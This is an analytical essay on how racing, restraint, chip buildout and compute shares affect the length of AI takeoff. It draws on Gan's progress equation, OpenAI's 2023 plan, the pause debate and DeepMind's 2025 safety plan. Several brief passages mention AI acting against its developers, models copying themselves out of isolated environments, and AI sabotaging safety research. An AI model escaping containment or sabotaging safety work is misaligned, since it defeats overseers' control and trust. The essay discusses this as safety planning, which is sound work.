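# How racing and restraint change the speed of AI takeoff

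## What takeoff speed is and which parts of it people decide

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating its own development to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. Nobody has yet seen a complete takeoff, and forecasts of its length range from a few weeks to more than a decade. The forecasts vary partly because nobody knows how hard the remaining research problems are or how much improvements in AI help to solve them. The rest of the variation comes from people's decisions about how many chips to build, how much computing power to spend on stronger models, and whether to slow down when a rival might not.

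### Takeoff, timelines and continuity

Takeoff is the time between two milestones named by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It starts with the *Automated Coder*, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places at the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It ends with *top-expert-dominating AI*, which the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, describes as AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

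Other writers measure a different stretch of AI progress, so their numbers are not directly comparable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two older definitions. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, calling decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff by economic growth and called it slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. The same takeoff can be classed differently under the two definitions, because a company could make most of the progress to superintelligence inside its own data centres before it sold much of the result.

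*Timelines* are forecasts of the date when a milestone will arrive. They can change without any change in the expected length of takeoff, and vice versa. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the Automated Coder, the milestone that marks the start of takeoff, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That change alone doesn't show whether takeoff would last six months or six years.

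Progress is *continuous* if it comes without large jumps. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2023 report that continuous progress can still be fast, though people often assume it must be slow. Scott Alexander, describing the report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down. Davidson expected progress to be gradual, but he estimated that it would take only about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

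The older label "slow takeoff" is misleading. In a gradual takeoff, early systems already speed research up a little, and later ones speed it up a lot. In Alexander's sketch of the two curves, AI in the "slow" world is therefore more advanced at every date than in the sudden one. Davidson dropped the label and forecast how many years takeoff would last.

The length of a takeoff matters most to plans that rely on learning from each released model before the next arrives. Each round of learning takes time because somebody must watch how people use and misuse the model, find what went wrong, work out a fix and build it into the next model. Believers in a gradual takeoff, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, expect each improvement to reach the public and show its effects before the next major advance. If one round takes six months, a five-year takeoff has room for ten rounds and an eighteen-month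 takeoff has room for three. Even three may be too many to expect, because progress speeds up towards the end. If an eighteen-month takeoff reaches the halfway point in capability after fifteen months, the second half lasts only three months, which is too short for a full round.

### The progress equation

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives that path from one equation for the pace of progress:

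$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Pace equals the current model's research productivity times research compute raised to the power ε. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same equation, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same calibration.

*F* is the capability of the best model, on an index that is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Ḟ is the pace, or the rate at which *F* changes. *K* is *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity that a company uses. The *research share*, *x*, is the fraction of compute that goes into making models more capable. The rest goes to customers or safety research. In Gan's baseline, half of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and compute doubles every six months.

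The function φ(F) gives the progress that a fixed amount of research compute yields with a model of capability *F*. It rises with *F* because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Gan sets it so that research on the same hardware goes ten times as fast at the finish as at the start. The exponent ε, the *research elasticity*, measures how strongly the pace responds to research compute. At ε = 1, doubling the compute would double the pace. Gan uses ε = 1/2, so doubling the compute raises the pace by about 41 percent, and doubling the pace takes four times the compute.

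In this equation, capability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 but covers the second half of the index in about three of the eighteen months. This illustrates Davidson's point that takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump.

### What people choose and what they discover

The share of compute used for research is most clearly a choice. A company's managers decide how to divide its compute among uses, and a government could limit how they do so.

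People also choose how fast compute grows, but many more of them are involved in that choice, and it faces harder limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors could in theory scale compute by several orders of magnitude, but because returns are uncertain, they build in steps and check the results before paying for more. Bigger projects also take longer to go from plan to product. The six-month doubling in Gan's baseline matches the trend in training compute since the early 2010s. If Epoch AI is right, that trend could weaken even if nobody decides to slow AI down.

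Companies also choose which models do the research. A company doesn't have to use its best model to develop the next one, although the term φ(F) is based on the assumption that it always does. One option in the AI Futures Project's August proposals would let companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, for AI research.

Other inputs are facts that people can only discover. One is ε, which depends on how far researchers can run work in parallel and on how much an extra experiment teaches once they have run the most promising ones. Another is the difficulty of the problem, since nobody yet knows how much research lies between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. The steepness of φ is also such a fact, because a company can decide whether its best model does research but not how good the model turns out to be at it.

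### How much a cut in research delays the finish

Suppose a company cuts its research share and holds it at the lower level. The climb from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 takes a fixed total of research, which the technology determines, and a smaller share accumulates that total more slowly. From this Gan obtains the length of takeoff *T* at any constant share *x*. Expressed in doubling times, the formula is:

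$$T(x) = D\,\log_2\big[\,1 + (2^{T_0/D} - 1)\,(x_0/x)^{\varepsilon}\,\big]$$

Here *x*₀ is the baseline share of 50 percent, *T*₀ is the baseline length of 18 months, and *D* is the doubling time of research capacity, (*xK*)^ε. When compute doubles every six months and ε = 1/2, *D* is twelve months. The expression in the first round brackets then equals 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83.

With a research share of 25 percent, the ratio of the shares is 2, its square root is 1.41, and the expression in square brackets comes to 3.59. Research capacity needs 22.1 months to grow by that factor, so halving the research share delays the finish by about four months. At 5 percent, the ratio is 10, its square root is 3.16, and the expression comes to 6.78. The takeoff then lasts about 33 months, so a tenfold cut in the research share less than doubles its length.

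This is partly because of the square root, which means that halving research compute lowers the pace at a given level of capability by only 29 percent. The rest is due to growth in compute. Total compute doubles in six months, so by then a company on half the usual share has as much research compute as a full-speed company had on the first day. From then on it could retrace the full-speed path exactly six months late. The true delay is shorter, because the company also makes some progress during those six months. By the same reasoning, a tenfold cut can never delay a company by more than about twenty months, the time compute takes to grow tenfold.

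Gan bases a policy on this property. A lab that starts its climb a year late can follow the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, and use the difference for safety. But if the lab abandons its restraint, the larger stock of chips is available immediately, which is a form of what forecasters call compute overhang.

The equation can also be used to compare the research share with the other things people choose. In the table below, the first two figures are Gan's, and the rest come from putting other values into the same equation, with the same calibration.

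| What changes from the baseline | Length of takeoff (months) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Research share of 25 percent | 22.1 |
| Research share of 5 percent | 33.1 |
| Compute doubles every twelve months instead of six | 22.5 |
| Compute stays at its starting level | 31.7 |
| The Automated Coder does the research throughout | 30.1 |
| Research share of 5 percent, and compute stays at its starting level | 100 |

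Halving the growth rate of compute does about as much as halving the research share. The more important result is in the last row, where compute stops growing and a tenfold cut in research adds 68 months, compared with 15 while compute keeps doubling. A limit on research alone becomes less effective as companies build more data centres, so anyone who wants a long takeoff has to consider construction as well as how companies use the compute they already have.

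These figures are all months in a scenario. The eighteen-month baseline comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan imposed the 50 percent research share, assumed the elasticity and the tenfold rise in research speed, and then scaled the equation to yield eighteen months, so the result is not evidence that a takeoff would last that long. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

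The delay from a given cut varies less than the starting figure does. Under the other assumptions, which are also guesses, cutting the share from 50 to 5 percent adds about 11 months to a nine-month takeoff and about 18 months to a three-year one.

### Whether technical limits or strategy set the speed

One view is that technical limits mostly determine takeoff speed. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI can fully automate research. Progress in algorithms may meet diminishing returns, or it may depend on hardware, data or theoretical insight that AI cannot easily speed up. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a company that might be able to run a hundred million AI researchers. The first few thousand would do everything possible without a new training run or chip factory, and the rest would sit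 idle. A company would then gain little by being reckless.

Critics reply that this argument underrates both the speedup from AI research and the ability of very capable systems to work around obstacles. Another difficulty is that people at least partly control a hardware bottleneck, because they decide whether to build chip factories.

Technical facts could also make takeoff fast whatever anyone decides. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of gradualist forecasts, think someone might find a new kind of AI that works so much better than deep learning that calculations about compute would no longer matter. Their favourite precedent is the step from chimpanzees to humans, which they see as a sudden gain of new abilities. Cutting research might delay such a discovery, but it would do little to slow the progress that followed. Evidence from existing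 models gives this view limited support. Sarma and colleagues cite work in which apparently sudden gains in ability became smooth once researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. That finding is about deep learning, though, and may not apply to a new kind of AI.

The opposing school holds that strategy changes the speed a great deal. It starts from the term *xK*, every part of which people decide. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which attempts at restraint can target. Gan's model shows how large the effect of strategy could be in principle. Three companies racing one another finish in 18 months, but they take 69 months under a rule that binds them all and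 is chosen to maximise their joint payoff. To follow that rule, they would have to cut capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, which is far stricter than anything a government has imposed.

This view is weakest on feasibility. The essay describes the prospects for restraint as fairly poor in absolute terms, and worse between countries than within one. An input can depend entirely on human decisions and still be outside any single company's control if each company expects the others to press on.

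Neither school can settle the matter by pointing to what people are free to choose, because the effect of a choice depends on ε, which people have to discover. Cutting the research share from 50 percent to 5 percent lengthens Gan's eighteen-month takeoff to about 37 months if ε is 1, but only to between 27 and 28 months if ε is 1/4. As ε approaches zero, the research share stops affecting the length of takeoff. Companies' internal measures of research productivity are the records most likely to narrow down the value of ε, but Sarma and colleagues observe that outsiders do not get to see them.

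## OpenAI's 2023 plan for an early, slow takeoff and the chip buildout that followed

In 2023, OpenAI hoped to make takeoff slower by having it start sooner. That February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

AGI could come soon or late, and the step from the first AGI to much stronger successors could be slow or fast. Altman (2023) wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He argued that reaching AGI soon would make it easier for developers to coordinate, and would probably slow takeoff because the compute overhang would be smaller. A slow takeoff would give people time to adapt to AI and to learn by experiment how to make it safe. Altman's takeoff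 begins at AGI, which probably comes later than the Automated Coder, but his reasoning about the compute overhang applies to either starting point.

The plan also allowed for restraint. OpenAI wanted to release increasingly powerful models and learn from how people used them. It thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit growth in the compute used for new models, and that slowing down together at critical moments would probably be important. The company expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even if it started slowly.

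### How an early start could slow takeoff

A *compute overhang* is existing compute that nobody is yet using for AI progress. If researchers work out how to build AGI when it takes nearly all the chips they can get, they can develop stronger successors only as fast as factories make more chips. If the same discovery comes ten years later, when chips are cheap and plentiful, the first AGI might run on a small cluster, and its developer could immediately use a vast stock of other chips to develop successors.

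A late, slow takeoff would be safer than an early, slow one, because people would have more years to prepare. The case for an early start therefore needs two further claims. One is that a slow takeoff becomes less likely as the years pass, because chips get better and investors have more money to spend on them. The other is that a month during takeoff is more useful for preparing than a month before it. Supporters of the plan argue that safety researchers learn most from very capable systems and can use each generation to help make the next one safe. They add that governments usually legislate in response to events, and that the public adapts to AI by living with it.

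The progress equation gives a rough price for this trade. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives a year early because somebody has a better idea, while compute doubles every six months as before. Companies then start the takeoff with a quarter of the chips they would otherwise have had. With the calibration Gan uses, the takeoff lasts

$$12\,\log_2\big(1 + 1.83 \times \sqrt{4}\,\big) \approx 26.6 \text{ months}$$

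instead of 18. It starts twelve months sooner and ends about three and a half months sooner. People lose a year of preparation and gain 8.6 months of takeoff, which is a good bargain only if a month during takeoff is worth at least 1.4 times as much as a month before it. That seems plausible for safety research on advanced models. It is harder to believe for things like building a competent regulator, which takes years and doesn't require an Automated Coder to exist.

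The calculation also depends on why AGI comes early. If a company reaches AGI a year sooner by buying a year's worth of extra chips, it starts takeoff with the same number of chips it would have had later. The takeoff still lasts eighteen months, but there is one year less to prepare for it. So the plan works if early progress comes from ideas rather than more chips.

Readers of the plan disagreed about whether the overhang was small in 2023. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that developers still had plenty of room to increase their use of compute. If AGI had arrived in the next few years, its developer could have scaled it up quickly by spending more. Another commenter took Altman to mean that ten years of delay would make chips so good that a small cluster, or even a laptop, might be enough for AGI. Both can be right,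 because the first was considering the chips a developer could soon buy and the second was considering how much chips improve over a decade. But only the second point supports starting early, and it matters less than the first if takeoff is only a few years away.

Altman's claim about coordination also has some merit. In 2023 there were only a few leading developers, all Western, and most took the risks of AI seriously. Training a leading model also took so much hardware that it was hard to hide. With more time, more companies could catch up, including some in China. But an early start only helps if the companies use it to coordinate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought that releasing ChatGPT had instead intensified the race and brought AGI closer.

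### Altman's search for more chips

In early 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely doubted that Altman would get the money but thought the attempt contradicted the plan. If a chip shortage would keep takeoff slow, a huge increase in supply would remove that limit. Lovely argued that more chips would bring AGI closer and speed up what came after it, without necessarily increasing understanding.

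Defenders of the chip project replied that heavy investment before AGI is to be expected in a slow takeoff. If AI becomes useful gradually, it earns more money each year, and investors fund more hardware for it. Developers use each new batch of chips as soon as it arrives, see what the larger models do, and fix what goes wrong. In their view, the danger is that the world fills up with powerful chips for games, cameras and drones while nobody works on general AI, until someone finds the right algorithm and suddenly has all that hardware to run it on. Some defenders also argued that chips designed for today's models might be poorly suited to later designs, which would limit a sudden jump.

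The reply is right that a gradual takeoff and a large buildout would probably occur together, but that doesn't mean the buildout makes takeoff gradual. The buildout's effect is the difference between a world where Altman gets his factories and an otherwise identical world where he doesn't. The world with the factories has more chips when takeoff begins and adds more each month. The factories could also switch to other chip designs over time, since their owners will make whatever sells.

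Two thought experiments show why speeding things up can't always slow takeoff. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, takeoff might last a day. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then resumed their work, the pause wouldn't change the speed of takeoff. That speed depends on which inputs advance ahead of the others. Someone who thinks chips are the bottleneck and wants a slow takeoff should welcome progress in almost anything else before chips.

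Using chips as they arrive doesn't get rid of the overhang either, because a company could switch the chips that serve customers to research. In Gan's baseline, doing so at the start of takeoff would raise the company's research share from 50 to 95 percent and shorten the takeoff from 18 months to 14.6. The company would lose a lot of revenue, so this may never happen, but a company that believed it was about to win or lose the race might accept the loss.

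Lovely is therefore more likely to be right about how the chip project affects speed. His critics are right that finding problems on a series of gradually larger models helps with safety, but developers could do that with a slower buildout too.

### The same argument against a pause

On 22 March 2023, a month after OpenAI published its plan, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

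Opponents of a pause used the overhang argument against it. If companies stop training but chipmakers keep working, unused compute piles up, and progress after the pause is faster than it would have been without one. *Agreements Have a Clock* also assumes that compute keeps growing while research stands still.

A six-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff would delay its finish by only about 2.4 months if chip construction continued. Compute would double during the pause, so the takeoff would then last about 14.4 months, for a total of 20.4 months including the pause. The second half of the climb in capability, when the most powerful systems appear, would shrink from about 2.9 months to 2.5. If chip construction stopped too, takeoff would still last 18 months after the pause and would finish six months later than without one.

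In this equation, growth in compute cancels more than half the effect of a pause on research alone, but the pause doesn't bring the finish forward. The pause does net harm only if losing less than two weeks from the second half outweighs gaining six months to study an Automated Coder. That could be true if nearly all useful safety work happens at the very end, but this isn't the obvious reading of OpenAI's own case for learning from each model in turn.

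A simple model from the debate over the pause gives opponents a stronger argument, because it adds better algorithms to the things that can pile up. Capability in the model is the sum of three logarithms:

$$C = \log(\text{investment}) + \log(\text{hardware efficiency}) + \log(\text{software efficiency})$$

Investment is the money spent on training, hardware efficiency is the computation each dollar buys, and software efficiency is the capability each unit of computation yields. Each has a ceiling, and its overhang is the distance left to that ceiling. Takeoff starts when *C* reaches a fixed threshold and ends when all three overhangs are zero.

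Because the threshold is fixed, if one input has progressed less by the start of takeoff, the others must have progressed more. If a pause mainly holds back algorithms, companies reach the threshold later, with bigger budgets, better chips, and more software improvements still to find. This software overhang is the worst kind to have left because it is the largest of the three in the model and the one AI researchers can use up fastest. Better software doesn't need a new factory.

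Companies with bigger budgets can also run more AI researchers. After training an AI, a company can run many copies of it on the same computers. In the model, a hundredfold increase in training spending lets the company run ten times as many copies. Because the copies partly duplicate one another's work, they find software improvements only about three times as fast.

The simulations tested higher investment rather than a pause, but both work the same way, by leaving more software progress for later. In one test, companies used up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff, and peak speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year, in units equivalent to compute. When the simulation included the extra copies, peak speed rose from 24 to 52. The important result is that peak speed increased. The speeds themselves are not meant literally, because several parameters are arbitrary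 and others were chosen so that takeoff would begin near 2040.

That result counts against OpenAI's plan at least as much as against a pause. In the model, spending more to bring takeoff forward also makes it faster. The exception is when timelines are long enough that investment would have reached its ceiling before takeoff anyway. In that case, early spending doesn't change the peak.

The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. The 2023 letter proposed pausing giant training runs. If companies had spent the six months improving algorithms on smaller models, they would have used up some of the software overhang while investment in training was on hold. By the model's logic, this should lower the peak, unless companies had enough spare chips to catch up on training as soon as the pause ended. A pause on all AI research would be more likely to have the effect its opponents feared.

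The model leaves out several things that could change its conclusion. It treats the investment overhang as fixed, but the overhang grows as the world makes more chips. Spending early leaves less time for that growth, which supports OpenAI's argument. The model also measures takeoff's top speed but gives little information about how long people have before takeoff reaches that speed. Finally, it describes how fast takeoff could go without restraint. A pause that gave governments time to set up working controls could lead to a slower takeoff even with a larger overhang.

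### The buildout by late 2026

Spending has moved a good way towards Altman's $7 trillion, which looked absurd in 2024. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. That is nearly three times the level of two years before, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that a wider group of nine American and Chinese companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Some of this money is not spent on AI, so the totals are an imperfect measure of compute.

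The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. If the 2.5-fold trend holds, the total computing power of all AI chips will grow at about the same rate.

The leading developers have grown faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew even faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that increase at about seventeenfold, or roughly fourfold a year, which means doubling every six months, the same rate as in Gan's baseline. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

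The computing capacity of the largest data centres has grown at a rate between the two. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

All these rates can go into the progress equation, in which takeoff lasts 31.7 months if compute never grows. If compute doubles every *d* months, research capacity grows at a rate γ = ln 2 / 2*d*, where the 2 comes from the square root in Gan's calibration, and the length of takeoff is

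$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln(1 + 31.7\,\gamma)$$

| Compute doubles every | Closest real growth rate | Length of takeoff (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Somewhat faster than the 2023 surge in new chips | 15.2 |
| 6 months | OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025 | 18.0 |
| 7 months | The largest single data centre since August 2024 | 19.0 |
| 9 months | New chips worldwide since 2024 | 20.7 |
| Never | None | 31.7 |

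Takeoff length varies fairly little across plausible growth rates. If compute doubles every four months instead of every nine, takeoff is five and a half months shorter. But the table understates the effect of a faster buildout because every row starts with the same stock of chips. If compute also doubled every four months during the year before takeoff, companies would start with twice as many chips as in the baseline and finish in about 12.4 months. More chips would probably also make takeoff start earlier, which the equation leaves out.

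The six-month rate may not last. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, all the AI chips sold up to around that time were equivalent to a little over 15 million H100s. If the five kept doubling their compute every six months while the world's stock doubled every nine, they would be using every AI chip in just under two years. One developer could keep up the pace for longer by taking chips from the others or from cloud customers. For all five together, the nine-month rate, with a takeoff of about 21 months, is probably closer to what factories can supply.

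Power and money also limit the buildout. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June that by the third quarter of 2026 the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on construction than their businesses brought in. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. But Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, suggested that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the next constraint on compute.

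Governments could have more influence over the chip buildout than you would expect from the number of companies involved. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A US government decision to speed up or slow down construction would therefore affect most of the world's supply, at least until builders moved elsewhere.

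OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on chips staying scarce during takeoff, but it didn't account for how its own success would encourage chip production. Epoch AI notes that the sixfold growth of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the growth, and other companies' products would have drawn in investors eventually. Still, showing how useful AI could be was bound to attract money for chips.

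### What OpenAI said about pace in 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI was arguing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American federal law, that elected governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab, company or interest group. It said governments should base the decision on good information about what AI can do, how well safeguards work and what other countries are doing. In September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

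Much of the blueprint aims to get that information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would track how much AI was speeding up its own development and advise policymakers on the pace. It would also evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend safeguards. Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

OpenAI now asked the government to invest in compute, energy and infrastructure, and called American leadership in compute "a frontier safety strategy". The reasoning is that a country with a large lead has more room to be careful, and has the computers to test dangerous systems and defend against them. That may be true, but it differs from Altman's 2023 argument that having fewer spare chips would keep takeoff slow. If the government took this advice and the extra chips went to AI research, takeoff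 would get shorter unless the government also used its new information to slow that research.

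## Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan and its assumption of gradual progress

OpenAI's 2023 plan depended on a slow takeoff. In April 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a plan that could in principle work even in a fast takeoff, as long as progress came without big jumps. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the company intends to stop people from misusing very capable AI and to stop the AI itself from knowingly acting against its developers' wishes. They focus on systems that match the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030.

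### What the plan assumes about speed

The plan's main assumption about the shape of progress is *approximate continuity*, meaning that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" if the inputs to AI progress (compute, data and research effort) grow fairly gradually. Shah and colleagues make no assumption about how fast capabilities grow in calendar time.

The plan can tolerate sudden improvements if they are rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, don't take a model from useless to reliable at a task in one step, and are confined to a narrow skill. A model that suddenly becomes excellent at one thing will probably still fail at a long project because of the things it does badly.

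The plan also treats a runaway acceleration as plausible. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips *c*. Software efficiency *A* then grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta+1}$$

where λ measures how much extra research effort helps, β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and θ is a constant. If λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of the ratio λ/β from several kinds of software. For computer chess, where the data are best, it is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests that progress would slow down. In computer vision and three other fields the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which makes it too optimistic about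 growth, and holds the total stock of chips fixed, which makes it too pessimistic. This is weak evidence for a runaway acceleration, but enough to justify planning for one.

The two assumptions are compatible because the plan counts research done by AI as an input to progress. If AI becomes an expert AI researcher, capabilities may jump in a short time, but research effort will have jumped too, so the continuity assumption still holds.

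The continuity assumption is therefore easier to satisfy than it sounds. Progress at any speed is consistent with it if a surge in automated research explains the speed. A large gain from a small amount of extra compute and research would refute it. This could happen if someone suddenly discovered a new kind of AI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider possible. Shah and colleagues accept that they would then have to rethink the plan.

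### The evidence for continuity

Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are already trying to improve. Researchers usually divide the work into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Shah and colleagues cite a historical search that found several cases in which some measure of a technology jumped at once by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But the people who ran it had looked hard for such cases, and they concluded that one was fairly unlikely in AI.

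The evidence from AI itself is more direct. One study predicted overall scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much compute. Another predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. A third found that a measure of general competence rose smoothly as compute grew by a factor of 100,000.

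Performance on individual tasks is less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step. Their two examples, a set of mathematical word problems and a test designed to trip up language models, both involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute. Finer scoring makes many apparent jumps disappear, but they warn against being too reassured by this, because users care whether the answer is right and researchers often look for a smoother measure only after they have seen the jump.

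The evidence that fits the continuity assumption least well concerns improvements made after training. Researchers raised models' performance on one cybersecurity test by up to twenty times by giving them tools, letting them reason step by step and making similar changes. These techniques can be cheap, and if an outsider discovers one that works on a released model, every user could gain the ability before anybody has tested it for safety. The improvement would probably be narrow, so it wouldn't necessarily violate the assumption, but it could still be dangerous.

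The evidence supports continuity fairly well for models that are close together in size, but the developer decides how close together they are. If a company trains its next model with a hundred times the compute, and nothing in between, progress can seem abrupt even if capabilities rise smoothly with compute.

### Why smooth progress can still arrive suddenly

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points to a model's score on a broad test. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a ten-point gain takes about 20 months. If competition pushes growth up to a hundredfold a year, the same gain takes six months. The relationship between compute and the score is the same in both cases.

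Competition is one reason inputs might surge like this. A company that fears being overtaken may buy chips earlier, move chips from customers to research, and let AI do research before it fully understands how the AI behaves. These steps make capabilities grow faster without making the plan's assumption false.

The 18-month takeoff path published by Gan shows how large the difference can be. With the calibration of the progress equation used so far, capability after *t* months is

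$$F(t) = -\log_{10}\left[1 - 0.9\,\frac{2^{t/12}-1}{2^{1.5}-1}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of total research capacity the company has used by month *t*. The logarithm and the 0.9 come from Gan's assumed tenfold rise in research speed. After twelve months the fraction is 1/1.83, or about 0.55, and *F* is about 0.29.

A company that reviewed its safety plan every six months would find that the capability index was about 0.10 at the first review, 0.29 at the second and 1.00, the end of takeoff, at the third. About 70 percent of the change would come between the last two reviews. If the reviewers noticed at month 12 that progress had doubled from one half-year to the next, and expected it to double again, they would still predict an index of less than 0.7 at month 18.

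Monthly reviews would help, but the last month alone covers as much of the index as the first eleven.

Each third of the index takes the same amount of research, counting both the speedup from better models and the growth in compute. But the first third takes nearly 13 months, the second takes less than four, and the last takes six weeks. Gan calculates that the pace of research rises 28-fold over the takeoff.

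### What the plan needs continuity for

DeepMind uses its assumption of gradual progress to justify learning as it goes. If capabilities follow trends, the company can test its safety methods on each model, find the mistaken assumptions that only show up as models improve, and correct them before the next model. It can also prepare for specific dangers in advance, for example by strengthening the isolated environments in which it runs models before any model can copy itself out of them.

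Assuming continuity also lets Shah and colleagues leave some problems for later, namely superintelligence and the risk that a model's goals change as it reasons and learns new concepts. They expect to notice these dangers early enough to work on them, as long as safety research accelerates along with everything else.

That condition matters more than the smoothness of the curve. If safety research progressed at a constant rate throughout Gan's 18-month path, two-thirds of it would be finished before the capability index reached 0.3. By the end, the company would learn one twenty-eighth as much about safety per unit of capability gained as it did at the start.

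Shah and colleagues plan to avoid this by having AI do more and more of the safety work. They argue that AI will probably speed up safety and capability research at similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets. They don't know whether this will last, and say that safety research may need extra investment if it doesn't.

This answer is sensible for work done inside a computer, but less convincing for the parts of the plan that involve people. Shah and colleagues point out that users often discover abilities that a company's own tests have missed, which is a reason to release models in stages. A six-week release period is ample at the start of takeoff, but at the end it covers a third of the whole climb. People also have to check the safety research that AI produces, particularly if the AI might be sabotaging it.

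### Triggers instead of dates

The best defence of the plan is that safety engineers don't need to predict how fast AI will progress if they tie their precautions to what models can do. If capability doubles in a week, a trigger based on capability goes off by the end of that week, whereas a review scheduled for next spring may come too late.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for severe risks, defines *critical capability levels* at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further precautions. It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes this safety margin inadequate, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

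Margins measured in inputs would work better under acceleration than margins measured in months. On Gan's path, three months covers about 4 percent of the capability index at the start and half of it at the end. Shah and colleagues mention both kinds as current practice, with inputs measured in "effective compute", which is the amount of compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

But a trigger only determines when the company should act. If DeepMind reviewed its precautions every time the index rose by 0.1, it would have six months before the first review and only ten days between the last two. Unless the company can do everything necessary in ten days, it has to slow down.

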